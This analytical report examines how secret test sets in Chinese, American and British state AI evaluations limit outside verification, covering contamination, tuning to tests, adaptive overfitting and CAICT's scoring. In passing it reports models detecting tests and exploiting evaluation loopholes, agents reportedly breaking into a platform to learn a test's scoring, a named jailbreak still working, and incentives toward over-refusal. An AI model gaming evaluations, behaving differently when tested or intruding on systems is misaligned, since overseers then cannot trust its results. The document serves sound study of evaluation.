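# Undisclosed test sets in state-run AI safety evaluations, and how far outsiders can check the results

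## Hidden test sets, the institutes that use them, and what checking a result means

A hidden test set is an unpublished collection of questions or tasks, with their answers or grading rules, that an evaluator uses to test AI models. Government institutes and state-backed research bodies in China, the United States and the United Kingdom keep some of their test material hidden. They release a score, a grade or a written judgement, which companies, officials and journalists rely on, usually without having seen any of the questions.

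Evaluators keep test questions secret because questions that enter a model's training data raise its score without raising its ability (researchers call this contamination), and because some questions about weapons or hacking would be risky to publish. This secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check. An exam board usually releases the paper after the exam, so a teacher who doubts a mark can go through the answers, but a hidden test set stays secret for as long as the evaluator wants to keep using it.

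### How a test works

The simplest test is a list of questions. A program sends each question to the model, stores the reply and passes it to a grader, which can be a person, a program or an AI model. The grader decides whether the answer passes. The score is the share of answers that pass, or the average mark if the grader can give partial credit.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark because a program can compare each letter with the answer key. Open questions give a fuller picture of what a model knows but are harder to mark. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's testers mark them. Subject experts write a rubric for each question, listing what a fully or partly correct answer must contain. A language model marks the replies against the rubric, and the institute calibrates this automatic grader with scores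 from human experts. It also adjusts the grading model's instructions over several rounds. The score therefore depends on the rubric and the grading instructions as well as on the model under test.

Some tests use tasks instead of questions. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model gets a set of software tools and has to find a piece of text that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. Marking is easy because the model either returns the text or doesn't. It is harder to design the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies the tools, handles errors and prompts the model for its next step. A poor scaffold can make a capable model score badly.

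Results also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary from run to run. Testers may also try many different prompts, give the model web access, or train it further on similar questions to find out what a determined user could get out of it. Evaluators call this elicitation. The AI Security Institute tunes its prompts on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would inflate the result.

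Automated tests of this kind take a few days, and the institute warns against making strong claims based on them alone. Slower methods supplement them. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of a model. In other studies, researchers compare people who have the model's assistance with people who have only an internet search. The institute considers the science of evaluation too young for any evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

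### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding the flaw in a piece of code or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A safety test, in the narrow sense, measures how the model responds to harmful requests. The basic version counts the refusals. Harder versions add attacks, which are tricks of wording or format that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One public example is MM-SafetyBench, which pairs an unsafe request with a related picture, because a picture of a bomb makes some models more likely to explain how to build one. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) lists this benchmark among the work of Shanghai AI Lab.

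A high score is worrying on a test of whether a model can answer questions about growing pathogens, but reassuring on a test of whether it refuses to answer them. The two tests also need different versions of the model. Safeguards (the refusals, filters and classifiers that should stop a model from giving harmful help) can hide an ability, so capability testers want them switched off. The AI Security Institute asks companies for a "helpful only" version of each model as well as the one the public will get. A refusal test on the helpful-only version would not show how the public version behaves. Readers who are told that the government tested a model therefore learn almost nothing unless they also know which version it had and which kind of test it ran.

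Safety testers also have to decide what counts as harm. In one paper described in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, researchers asked models how to diagnose sexually transmitted diseases and marked an answer as toxic because of a phrase about genital sex. A doctor would probably have accepted the answer. The Chinese word for "safety" (安全) adds to the ambiguity because it also means "security" (DigiChina, *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, 2025). Chinese evaluators test for outputs ranging from those the government considers harmful to the national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025), so a single "safety" score could cover either or both.

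Anyone relying on either kind of test also assumes that a model behaves the same way when tested as it does in use. That assumption has weakened, because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### The institutes

"State-linked institute" is a loose term for an evaluator that is part of a government or ministry, or that gets most of its backing from the state. These ties differ considerably between institutes.

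The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has the most direct link to China's central government. In its 2021 guide to products and services, *产品服务导册*, it calls itself a public research institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The guide lists testing, certification and consulting for government bodies and companies, including evaluations of "trustworthy AI". CAICT also manages an alliance of AI companies and universities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that many firms take CAICT's tests because a good score helps them win customers.

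Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institution that mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. Its safety work is secondary but productive. The lab runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform that ranks models on existing tests. Since July 2024 it has also worked with the Shanghai city government under the name Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory.

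The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is also a municipal body, although its abbreviation resembles those of national institutes abroad. It describes itself as a "new-type research and development institution" supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, and names CAICT among its partners. In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest wrote in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that the Beijing and Shanghai groups were competing for promotion to national status. Neither was promoted outright. China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 as a network that included CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab but not Beijing-AISI. Singer and colleagues explain that the association leaves testing to its members.

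The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the federal government's new term for AI, described in Terrill (2026), *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Most of its model assessments came out under the name CAISI.

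CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security and assessments of both American and "adversary" systems. The mandate also includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", which is an unusual duty for a neutral examiner.

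The centre has also grown closer to the White House. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. That last claim needs qualifying, because the centre's news list at NIST has an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and on 24 November the centre opened a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment.

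The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like the American centre, it began as an entirely new government organisation. It tests some models before their release and needs the cooperation of the companies that make them to do so.

Each of these bodies answers to someone with an interest in the results, whether a ministry promoting its industry, a city hoping for a national role, or a government competing with others over technology. Their measurements can still be correct, but that interest makes it more important to know how much of the measurement outsiders can see.

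### What an evaluator can disclose

An evaluator who publishes a result makes at least six separate decisions about what to disclose, and can choose partial disclosure for each.

| Item | Open | Partly open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions or tasks | The full set | Some samples, or the topics and the number of questions | No description beyond "safety" or "cyber" |
| Answers and grading rules | Answer key and complete rubrics | A general rule, such as "a refusal passes" | Marks only |
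| Grader | The exact program or AI model, with its instructions | "Experts" or "an AI model" | No mention |
| Model version and settings | Exact version, temperature, tools, number of attempts | Product name and month of the test | Neither version nor settings |
| Raw responses | Every reply | A few chosen replies | Totals only |
| Names attached to the scores | Each model beside its score | The best performers only | Anonymous labels |

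Decisions about what to disclose are partly independent. An evaluator can publish its grading rules without naming the models, or name every model without describing the grader. But disclosing one item can reveal another. Raw responses tend to reveal the questions, because a chatbot's reply often repeats what the user asked. Detailed rubrics tend to reveal them too.

A test set hidden from the public may still be visible to the company whose model is being tested. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so an institute can test it on its own machines without sending the questions elsewhere. Most leading American models run only on their makers' servers or those of a cloud provider, so the institute has to send the questions there. The company, which has the most to gain from knowing the questions, could in principle keep a copy. A hidden test set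 that some outside parties may have seen, in this way or another, is called semi-private. The AI Security Institute mentions guarantees against logging the questions as one way to protect a test.

Some evaluators keep a bank of questions and draw a set from it for each round of testing. This lets them change the questions between rounds, and they could publish the questions from a past round without revealing the rest of the bank. However, two models tested in different rounds may have been given different questions.

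Companies also face limits on how far they can check the results. The AI Security Institute wants developers to have enough information to trust its findings and act on them, "without revealing our full testing methodology". The institute and the companies had not settled how much information is enough.

### Reproduction, replication and audit

Suppose an institute sends 200 harmful requests to a chatbot and reports that the chatbot refused 180 of them, or 90%. Someone who doubts the figure can check it in three ways.

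Reproduction means running the same test on the same model again to see whether it gets the same score. To do this, an outsider needs the 200 requests, the rule for what counts as a refusal, the grader, and the exact model version and settings. The original replies are not necessary, but they help the outsider find where the results differ.

Even a faithful second run may give a slightly different number, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If each request had an independent 90% chance of a refusal, the number of refusals would have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. (The spread is smaller if the chatbot always refuses certain requests and never refuses others.) A second run with 176 refusals would therefore be unremarkable, but one with 150 would mean that the set-up differed or that the first figure was wrong. If the company has since withdrawn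 that version of the model, nobody can reproduce the test, whatever the institute publishes. Red teaming is also hard to reproduce, because testers usually try each scenario only once and a person cannot repeat a conversation the way a program can.

Replication means testing the same claim with different questions or methods. A university group might write its own set of 200 harmful requests, grade the replies by its own rule and count 140 refusals, or 70%. The group needs only the model's name and version and a testable claim from the institute, so replication is the natural choice when the questions are hidden. But it isn't possible if the institute has published its scores under anonymous labels, because the group would not know which model to test.

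Replication is also harder to interpret. With samples of this size, a gap of 20 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. But the group's requests may have been tougher, its grader may have been stricter, or the company may have loosened the safeguards between the two tests. None of these would make the institute's 90% wrong. If the group had found 89%, that would have given the institute's claim real support, though two sets of questions can miss the same problems.

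An audit is an inspection of the test and its records by someone with access that the public lacks. Suppose an auditor reads all 200 replies and finds 12 in which the chatbot apologised, declined, and then gave the instructions anyway. The grader had counted these as refusals because it looked for the apology. The correct figure is 168 refusals, or 84%. A reproduction with the same grader would have repeated the error and appeared to confirm the 90%, and the university group could not have found the error without the original replies.

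An audit requires the evaluator to share its questions, its rubrics, the model's replies, and preferably a record of any runs it left out of the published score. A plan written before the test also helps. The AI Security Institute writes down its methods, scoring rules and the form of its expected headline claims before it starts work on a new model, and an auditor could compare that plan with what the institute later reported. The questions can stay secret from the public throughout, but the public then has to trust the auditor, who may be unable to publish the 12 replies that changed the score.

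## Why evaluators keep test questions secret

Evaluators keep test questions secret for three reasons: the questions could contaminate training data, some would be dangerous to publish, and developers can tune a model to a test they know. Contamination is well documented, but its effect varies enormously between models. Secrecy makes tuning harder but doesn't prevent it, and only part of what evaluators withhold would be dangerous to publish.

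### How much contamination raises scores

Companies train language models on web text, and popular tests are widely available there. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search of DCLM-baseline, a large training corpus with text up to 2022. The search found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

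Having a test question in its training data doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. To measure the effect, researchers write a fresh equivalent of a public test and compare the two scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, OpenAI's 2021 set of school arithmetic problems. Human writers produced 2,108 new problems without help from AI. The researchers discarded those that failed quality checks, matched the size of the answers to GSM8k's, and kept 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k. The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop.

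Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems were simply harder. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and the participants picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Other participants solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8k existed, did about equally well on both sets. The models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8k questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions.

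The leading models may have seen the old problems in training and still shown no drop, because a model that is good at arithmetic will solve the new problems either way. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubted that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

More recent evidence is more direct than GSM1k. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, along with their correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test,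 including a spelling mistake in one of them, while DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%.

Qin and colleagues then marked the answer to every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This penalty may overstate the effect of the leak, since ERNIE could probably have answered some of the questions anyway, or understate it, since a model can benefit from having seen questions that it doesn't recite.

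Other researchers divide a test into a public half and a private half. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 500 public and 500 private tasks in which a model must use software tools. Most models did better on the public half, and the differences ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower to 9.6 points higher. OpenAI's models clustered around 8.4 points higher, while Anthropic's averaged 4.8 points higher. In *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, public and private scores for 47 model configurations were nearly equal, with a correlation of about 0.97. CAISI has made similar public-private comparisons for Chinese models.

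Contamination can therefore ruin a public test for one model but barely affect the results of another. Developers sometimes abandon a test for this reason. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had dropped a well-known public programming test, citing contamination and flawed grading.

### Other causes of a gap

A lower score on fresh questions is not always a sign of contamination. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, divide the observed gap into two parts:

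Δ = τ + b

Here Δ is the gap between the public and fresh scores, τ is the advantage from having seen the public questions, and b is the gap the same model would show if it had never seen them. A tester observes only Δ. b can come from harder or clumsier wording, a different mix of topics, or a grader that treats the two sets differently, and it can be large. Opoku and Banahene cite work by Xiao and Cheng in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

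Gaps can also arise by chance. If a model passes about half of the tasks in MCP-Atlas, its scores on two sets of 500 can easily differ by up to 6 points through sampling error alone. Every model also faces the same two halves, so if the public half were slightly easier, nearly all of them would score higher on it. MCP-Atlas treats the gaps as a reason to look further and not as proof of contamination, which seems right.

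Comparing scores on public questions and reworded versions can also miss contamination. Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on 400 public questions and on fresh rewordings, and found no advantage that pointed to contamination. They then trained four models on the public wording of 100 questions. Scores on those questions rose by 25 points, but scores on rewordings that were not in the training data rose by 19, so comparing the two versions would reveal only 6 points of the gain. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, although the uncertainty is wide (50% to 113%). Entirely new problems like those in GSM1k avoid this weakness, but it is harder to match their difficulty to that of the public questions.

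Contamination also doesn't justify permanent secrecy. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out, then publish the problems and every response. They had covered 162 problems and more than 50 models, and found strong signs of contamination in an older competition, AIME 2024. They object to private tests because outsiders can't verify the results and the owner may give some companies access. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it once three unrelated open models had reached 95% on it or in June 2025, whichever came first.

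State institutes have reasonable grounds for keeping test questions secret. New questions are expensive to write, and an institute that wants to compare this year's models with last year's needs the same questions, or at least equally hard ones. These reasons justify secrecy only while the questions are still in use.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set addresses only one of them. Evaluators also have to protect their grading material from the systems under test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's platform mainly, it seemed, to learn how a test was scored.

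### Tuning to the test

A developer can prepare a model for a test without seeing any of its questions. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing". The developer might generate similar examples for training, adapt the model to the answer format, or guess what the grader rewards.

To look for tuning, they reran a comparison by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than most of those on GSM1k, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder, so tuning may not explain all of the difference.

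Kimi's behaviour on another test, Terminal-Bench, raised suspicions of an actual leak. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without specifying the range of each voice. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. Choir voice ranges are common knowledge, so the model could have guessed them. But it also stated hidden rules of this kind while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

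Tuning a chatbot to an institute's safety test can make it safer if the developer trains it to refuse a wider range of dangerous requests. Training it to refuse only the test's particular phrasings raises its score but does little else. Secrecy helps because a developer who doesn't know the phrasings has to train for the wider range.

How much secrecy helps depends on how predictable the test is. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates companies preparing for public and private tests. One number in the simulation describes how closely what a company can prepare for from public information matches what the test scores, with 1 as a perfect match. The median was 0.98 for partly private tests and 0.91 for fully private ones. These figures are modelling assumptions, based partly on how real scores on related tests correlate, and not measurements of any government's test. If they are roughly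 right, a company can prepare for most of a private test using public information.

Secrecy also doesn't stop models from recognising tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research found both Chinese and American models doing this.

### How a hidden test wears out

A hidden test can lose its value even if no question leaks, because every score gives the developer some information about the answers. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score. Part of that version's lead is luck on those questions. If the developer builds ten more versions from the winner and again keeps the best, the luck accumulates.

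*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studied this problem for data analysis in general. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applied the idea to machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit answers and get a score back. With n questions and k submissions, the best score can exceed the entrant's true ability by roughly √(log k / n) if the entrant chooses all the submissions in advance. If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the excess can grow roughly as √(k/n).

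If an entrant makes 100 submissions to a test with 1,000 questions, the first formula gives √(4.6/1,000) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. The second gives √(100/1,000) ≈ 0.32, or 32 points. Both figures ignore constant factors, so they show how fast the problem grows but do not predict the inflation in a real test.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the faster growth with a simple attack on a test with two possible answers to each question. An entrant who knows none of the answers submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. On average, the kept sheets are right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines their small advantages. With the constants included, the expected scores on 1,000 questions are roughly as follows.

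| Submissions | Best single random sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

The entrant's true accuracy stays at 50% throughout. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final answers did no better than chance on questions that had not been used to calculate the earlier scores.

AI institutes are in less danger than the table suggests, because the attack requires control over each individual answer, which a developer who has never seen the questions doesn't have. A company that runs the model on its own servers and logs the questions could have it. Ordinary competitors may also do little damage. Blum and Hardt found hardly any score inflation in 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best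 learn little about the test set.

The simplest protection is to test rarely, which keeps k small. Returning scores in batches also helps. According to Blum and Hardt's summary, one of Dwork and colleagues' methods limits the error to about √(r log k / n), where r is the number of rounds in which the entrant can react to earlier scores. By the same rough measure, the error limit for 100 submissions in four rounds is about 14 points, compared with 32 if the entrant can react after every submission.

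Coarse grades work by limiting how much the developer can learn. Ten rounds of "pass" or "fail" can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of results, so a developer with a fixed strategy can end up with at most 1,024 different models. Ten exact scores on a test of 1,000 questions allow about 10³⁰ sequences. The fewer models the developer could end up with, the smaller the chance that one of them happens to fit the hidden questions.

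The grades have to be quite coarse, though. Blum and Hardt's attack still works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions that is about 3 percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages would not stop it. Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Dwork and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a more general version, in which the analyst can query the hidden data only through an algorithm.

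An entrant with several accounts can partly get around the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that submits several model families under different names would pose a similar problem for an institute.

Rare tests and coarse grades also limit what everyone other than the developers can learn. An official who reads that a model passed can't tell whether it passed comfortably or by one question, and the result may be for a version the company has since replaced. An institute could give developers coarse grades and publish exact scores later, but only if it no longer needed those questions.

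### When secrecy makes the tested party too cautious

Bank regulators face a similar choice when they run stress tests, which use a statistical model to project how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. They have to decide how much of the model to show the banks. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses this choice mathematically. If banks know the model, they can game it, for example by buying assets whose risk it underestimates. Secrecy deters this because the banks can't tell which assets those are. But secrecy may also lead a bank to avoid investments that would be good for society, for fear of failing the test.

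The regulator can solve this second problem by making the test easier. Even then, some disclosure may be best, for instance if banks have a high appetite for risk or a shortage of capital would do little harm. An earlier working paper, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2017), adds that when failing a bank does society a lot of harm, secrecy can be the wrong choice if the bank itself has either very much or very little to lose by failing. This may be because a bank with a lot to lose becomes too timid, while one with little to lose takes the risk regardless.

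In AI safety testing, the equivalent of underinvestment is excessive refusal. A developer who doesn't know where the institute draws the line may train a chatbot to refuse harmless questions about medicine, chemistry or computer security. The line can be hard to guess, as with the answer about sexually transmitted diseases that researchers marked as toxic. The pressure to refuse should be strongest where a company must pass the test before launching. The Next Web notes that China requires companies to pass content security assessments before releasing models to the public. Developers have less reason to be cautious when a test is voluntary, and the argument hardly applies to capability tests, which don't reward refusals.

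The theory doesn't specify how large this effect is for AI companies, but it suggests that an institute should treat the grading rule differently from the questions. A developer who knows the rule can tell which answers are acceptable, but still has to train a model to give them to unfamiliar questions.

American bank regulators have become somewhat more open about their stress-test models. Until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its models only broadly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Under rules from 2019, it gives more information on certain equations and key variables and shows how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it doesn't reveal the models fully. Practice questions could similarly show how an AI test works without revealing the test itself.

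A simpler objection to secret models applies equally to secret questions. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether the regulator's model is accurate, and uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to show that an inaccurate model could misdirect banks' resources. A regulator also has at least as much reason to hide a bad test as to hide a good one, which is the case Leitner and Williams explain.

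### Questions that are dangerous to publish

Some test material could help people do harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A test meant to settle this has to cover the knowledge that novices lack. For example, a question might describe a failed step in growing a pathogen, and its rubric would have to list the ways to fix it. The rubric is more dangerous than the question, because the question alone mostly describes a problem.

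The case is more mixed in cybersecurity. A task built around an unfixed software flaw gives attackers a target, but one built around a flaw that the software's makers have already fixed gives them little that they couldn't find elsewhere. If an institute uses both kinds, the danger of publishing tasks with unfixed flaws is no reason to withhold the others.

Refusal tests need a similar distinction between plain requests and the wording of attacks. Publishing a plain request, such as asking a chatbot how to make a bomb, poses little danger because anyone could think of it. Publishing the wording of a successful attack is riskier because it may work for a long time. The Next Web reported that in Neo Research's tests, "Do Anything Now", a trick that had been public for three years, still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6. Publication had given attackers a tool, but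 it had also given every developer three years to defend against it.

The argument that some test questions are too dangerous to publish is hard to test, because the obvious experiment would be to publish them and see whether anyone misused them. It is still a strong argument for keeping the most sensitive biology questions secret, and it applies for longer than the argument from contamination. An institute can release ordinary questions once it stops using them, but instructions for growing a pathogen remain dangerous after the test is retired.

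The risk that test questions could help someone build a weapon doesn't justify withholding everything about a test. Publishing the number of questions, the model version, the settings and the name of the grader would give a weapon-maker almost no help. That risk is also no reason to withhold questions about everyday coding or a country's image, even if they share a question bank with dangerous ones.

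## China: from CAICT's question bank to an anonymous grade

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark is a recurring test of how AI models respond to risky requests in Chinese. CAICT keeps a large bank of questions, uses some in each round, and usually publishes the scores without saying which model got which score. An outsider trying to check a result therefore doesn't have the questions or, usually, a score for a named model to compare with.

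### Building the question bank

The benchmark began as a separate project and is now the safety part of Fangsheng, CAICT's general platform for testing AI products. Fangsheng also tests what models can do and whether products are ready for commercial use. According to Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT published it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Tianjin University and a state laboratory. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu.

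CAICT builds the safety questions with a committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which CAICT manages. In 2024 the bank held about 400,000 questions in Chinese, some with images or video. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT said the bank had more than a million test items covering over 30 types of risk, and credited more than 30 partner organisations without naming them. If any of the partners also make models and have seen the questions, the bank is semi-private.

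As of August 2024, the questions fell into three groups. "Bottom lines and red lines" covered politically sensitive and illegal content, and data security covered personal privacy and company secrets. The third group, social ethics, included bias, insults, mental health and "AI consciousness".

Outsiders have trouble working out what some of these labels mean. One item under "AI consciousness" is 权利诉求, which Elmgren and Guest translate as "appeals for rights". They had found two typing errors elsewhere on CAICT's chart and wondered whether this was a third, because the Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same, but they judged "rights" more likely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, chose "appeal for power" in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025). The item could therefore test whether a chatbot asks for legal rights or whether it seeks control, and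 a single sample question would probably show which.

CAICT has disclosed some information about its questions. Ding's newsletter covered details of the first round's questions in 2024, and the January 2026 report explains how CAICT made its test for code-writing models. The testers turned code fragments from open-source projects into risky examples, then applied known attack methods to produce malicious instructions. The resulting set has more than 15,000 items and covers 9 programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods. But the report contains no sample items from this set or from the main bank.

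The coding test has 15,000 items covering nine languages, 14 functions and 13 attacks. These can combine in 1,638 ways, so if CAICT used every combination, each would have an average of about nine items. Many of the items are probably similar to one another, which would make the test less varied than its size suggests. A developer who saw a few dozen items might be able to guess what many of the others look like.

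CAICT researchers have also worked with researchers from Alibaba and Nanjing University on a benchmark outside this bank. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests short factual answers on safety-related subjects such as law, policy and ethics. It gives outsiders a view of how CAICT staff think about test design, but it is a different test and can't be used to reproduce an AI Safety Benchmark score. It also shows how closely CAICT works with Alibaba, whose models it grades.

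### The first round and its two scores

CAICT published its first results in April 2024, after testing eight language models. Six came from Chinese companies or state-backed labs: Alibaba's Qwen1.5, 360's 360gpt-pro, Zhipu's ChatGLM3, Baichuan, SenseTime's SenseChat and Shanghai AI Lab's InternLM.

The other two were Meta's Llama 2 and BAAI's AquilaChat2. BAAI had helped publish Fangsheng. Companies normally enter by registering, but Llama 2 is open-weight, so CAICT could test it without Meta's help.

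The round used 7,343 questions from a bank of 400,000, or less than 2%. They covered 12 categories, including gender bias, dangerous chemicals, pornographic content, intellectual property and "anti-human tendencies". If CAICT drew the questions at random, a score near 90% would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points overall, or 2.4 points for a single category of about 600 questions. The number of questions is therefore not a weakness, although a large sample can't make up for badly written questions or a poor grader.

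With random draws, publishing old questions would also do little to compromise later tests. Two separate draws of 7,343 questions from the whole bank would share about 135, or more if only part of the bank suits text models. A developer who had studied every question from one round would recognise very few in the next, though the studying would still help somewhat with questions built to the same pattern.

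CAICT calculated two scores for each model. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also gives credit for refusals. With A proper answers and F refusals among n questions:

Responsibility Score = A / n

Safety Score = (A + F) / n

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary models, each of which gets 1,000 questions.

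| Model | Proper answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers | Responsibility Score | Safety Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 700 | 200 | 100 | 70% | 90% |
| Helpful | 880 | 20 | 100 | 88% | 90% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The model that refuses everything is useless but gets a perfect Safety Score. The cautious and helpful models have the same Safety Score, although the cautious one refuses ten times as often. Publishing both scores solves this problem because the difference between them is the refusal rate, which a company would hide if it advertised only its Safety Score.

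The Responsibility Score is harder to interpret. Refusing is often the best response to a request for a dangerous chemical recipe, but under these definitions a refusal doesn't count towards this score. If 300 of the 1,000 questions should be refused, a model that handles every question perfectly gets 70%, the same as the cautious model. A reader would need to know how many such questions the test contains to tell the two models apart by this score alone.

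The results also depend a lot on how the grader sorts borderline replies, such as one that declines to give a recipe but explains why the chemical is dangerous. If the grader counted 50 such replies as proper answers instead of refusals, the cautious model's Responsibility Score would rise from 70% to 75% and its Safety Score would stay the same. The definitions require a proper answer to be accurate, so a harmless factual mistake could count against a model as much as working instructions for a bomb.

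### Scores without names

CAICT named the eight models and published eight Safety Scores, but did not say which score belonged to which model. A university group could retest all eight with its own questions and calculate a Safety Score for each, but there would be 40,320 ways to match its scores to CAICT's. Pairing them by rank, from highest to lowest, makes the two lists agree as closely as possible. If CAICT's grader had wrongly scored a less safe model above a safer one, the sorted lists might still look almost identical.

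The group could compare the lists as a whole. If CAICT's lowest score were 60% and every model scored above 90% in the retest, the two tests would differ in difficulty or grading. But the group still couldn't tell whether any of CAICT's scores was wrong.

Later rounds followed the same practice. At the end of 2024, CAICT tested nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and seven language models against various attacks. ChinAI notes that CAICT did not publicly attribute the scores to companies. CAICT also measured how often models hallucinate, or make things up. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* shows results for 15 models. All had hallucination rates above 10%, and the rates varied widely. A hospital choosing a chatbot would need to know each model's rate.

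CAICT has also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher under certain attacks. That could mean an increase from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Without the model's name, outsiders can't measure the starting rate themselves.

In one exception, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group named DeepSeek R1 when they reported that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. R1 is an open-weight model, so others can run it and make their own count if they can work out what CAICT and Ant Group considered sensitive.

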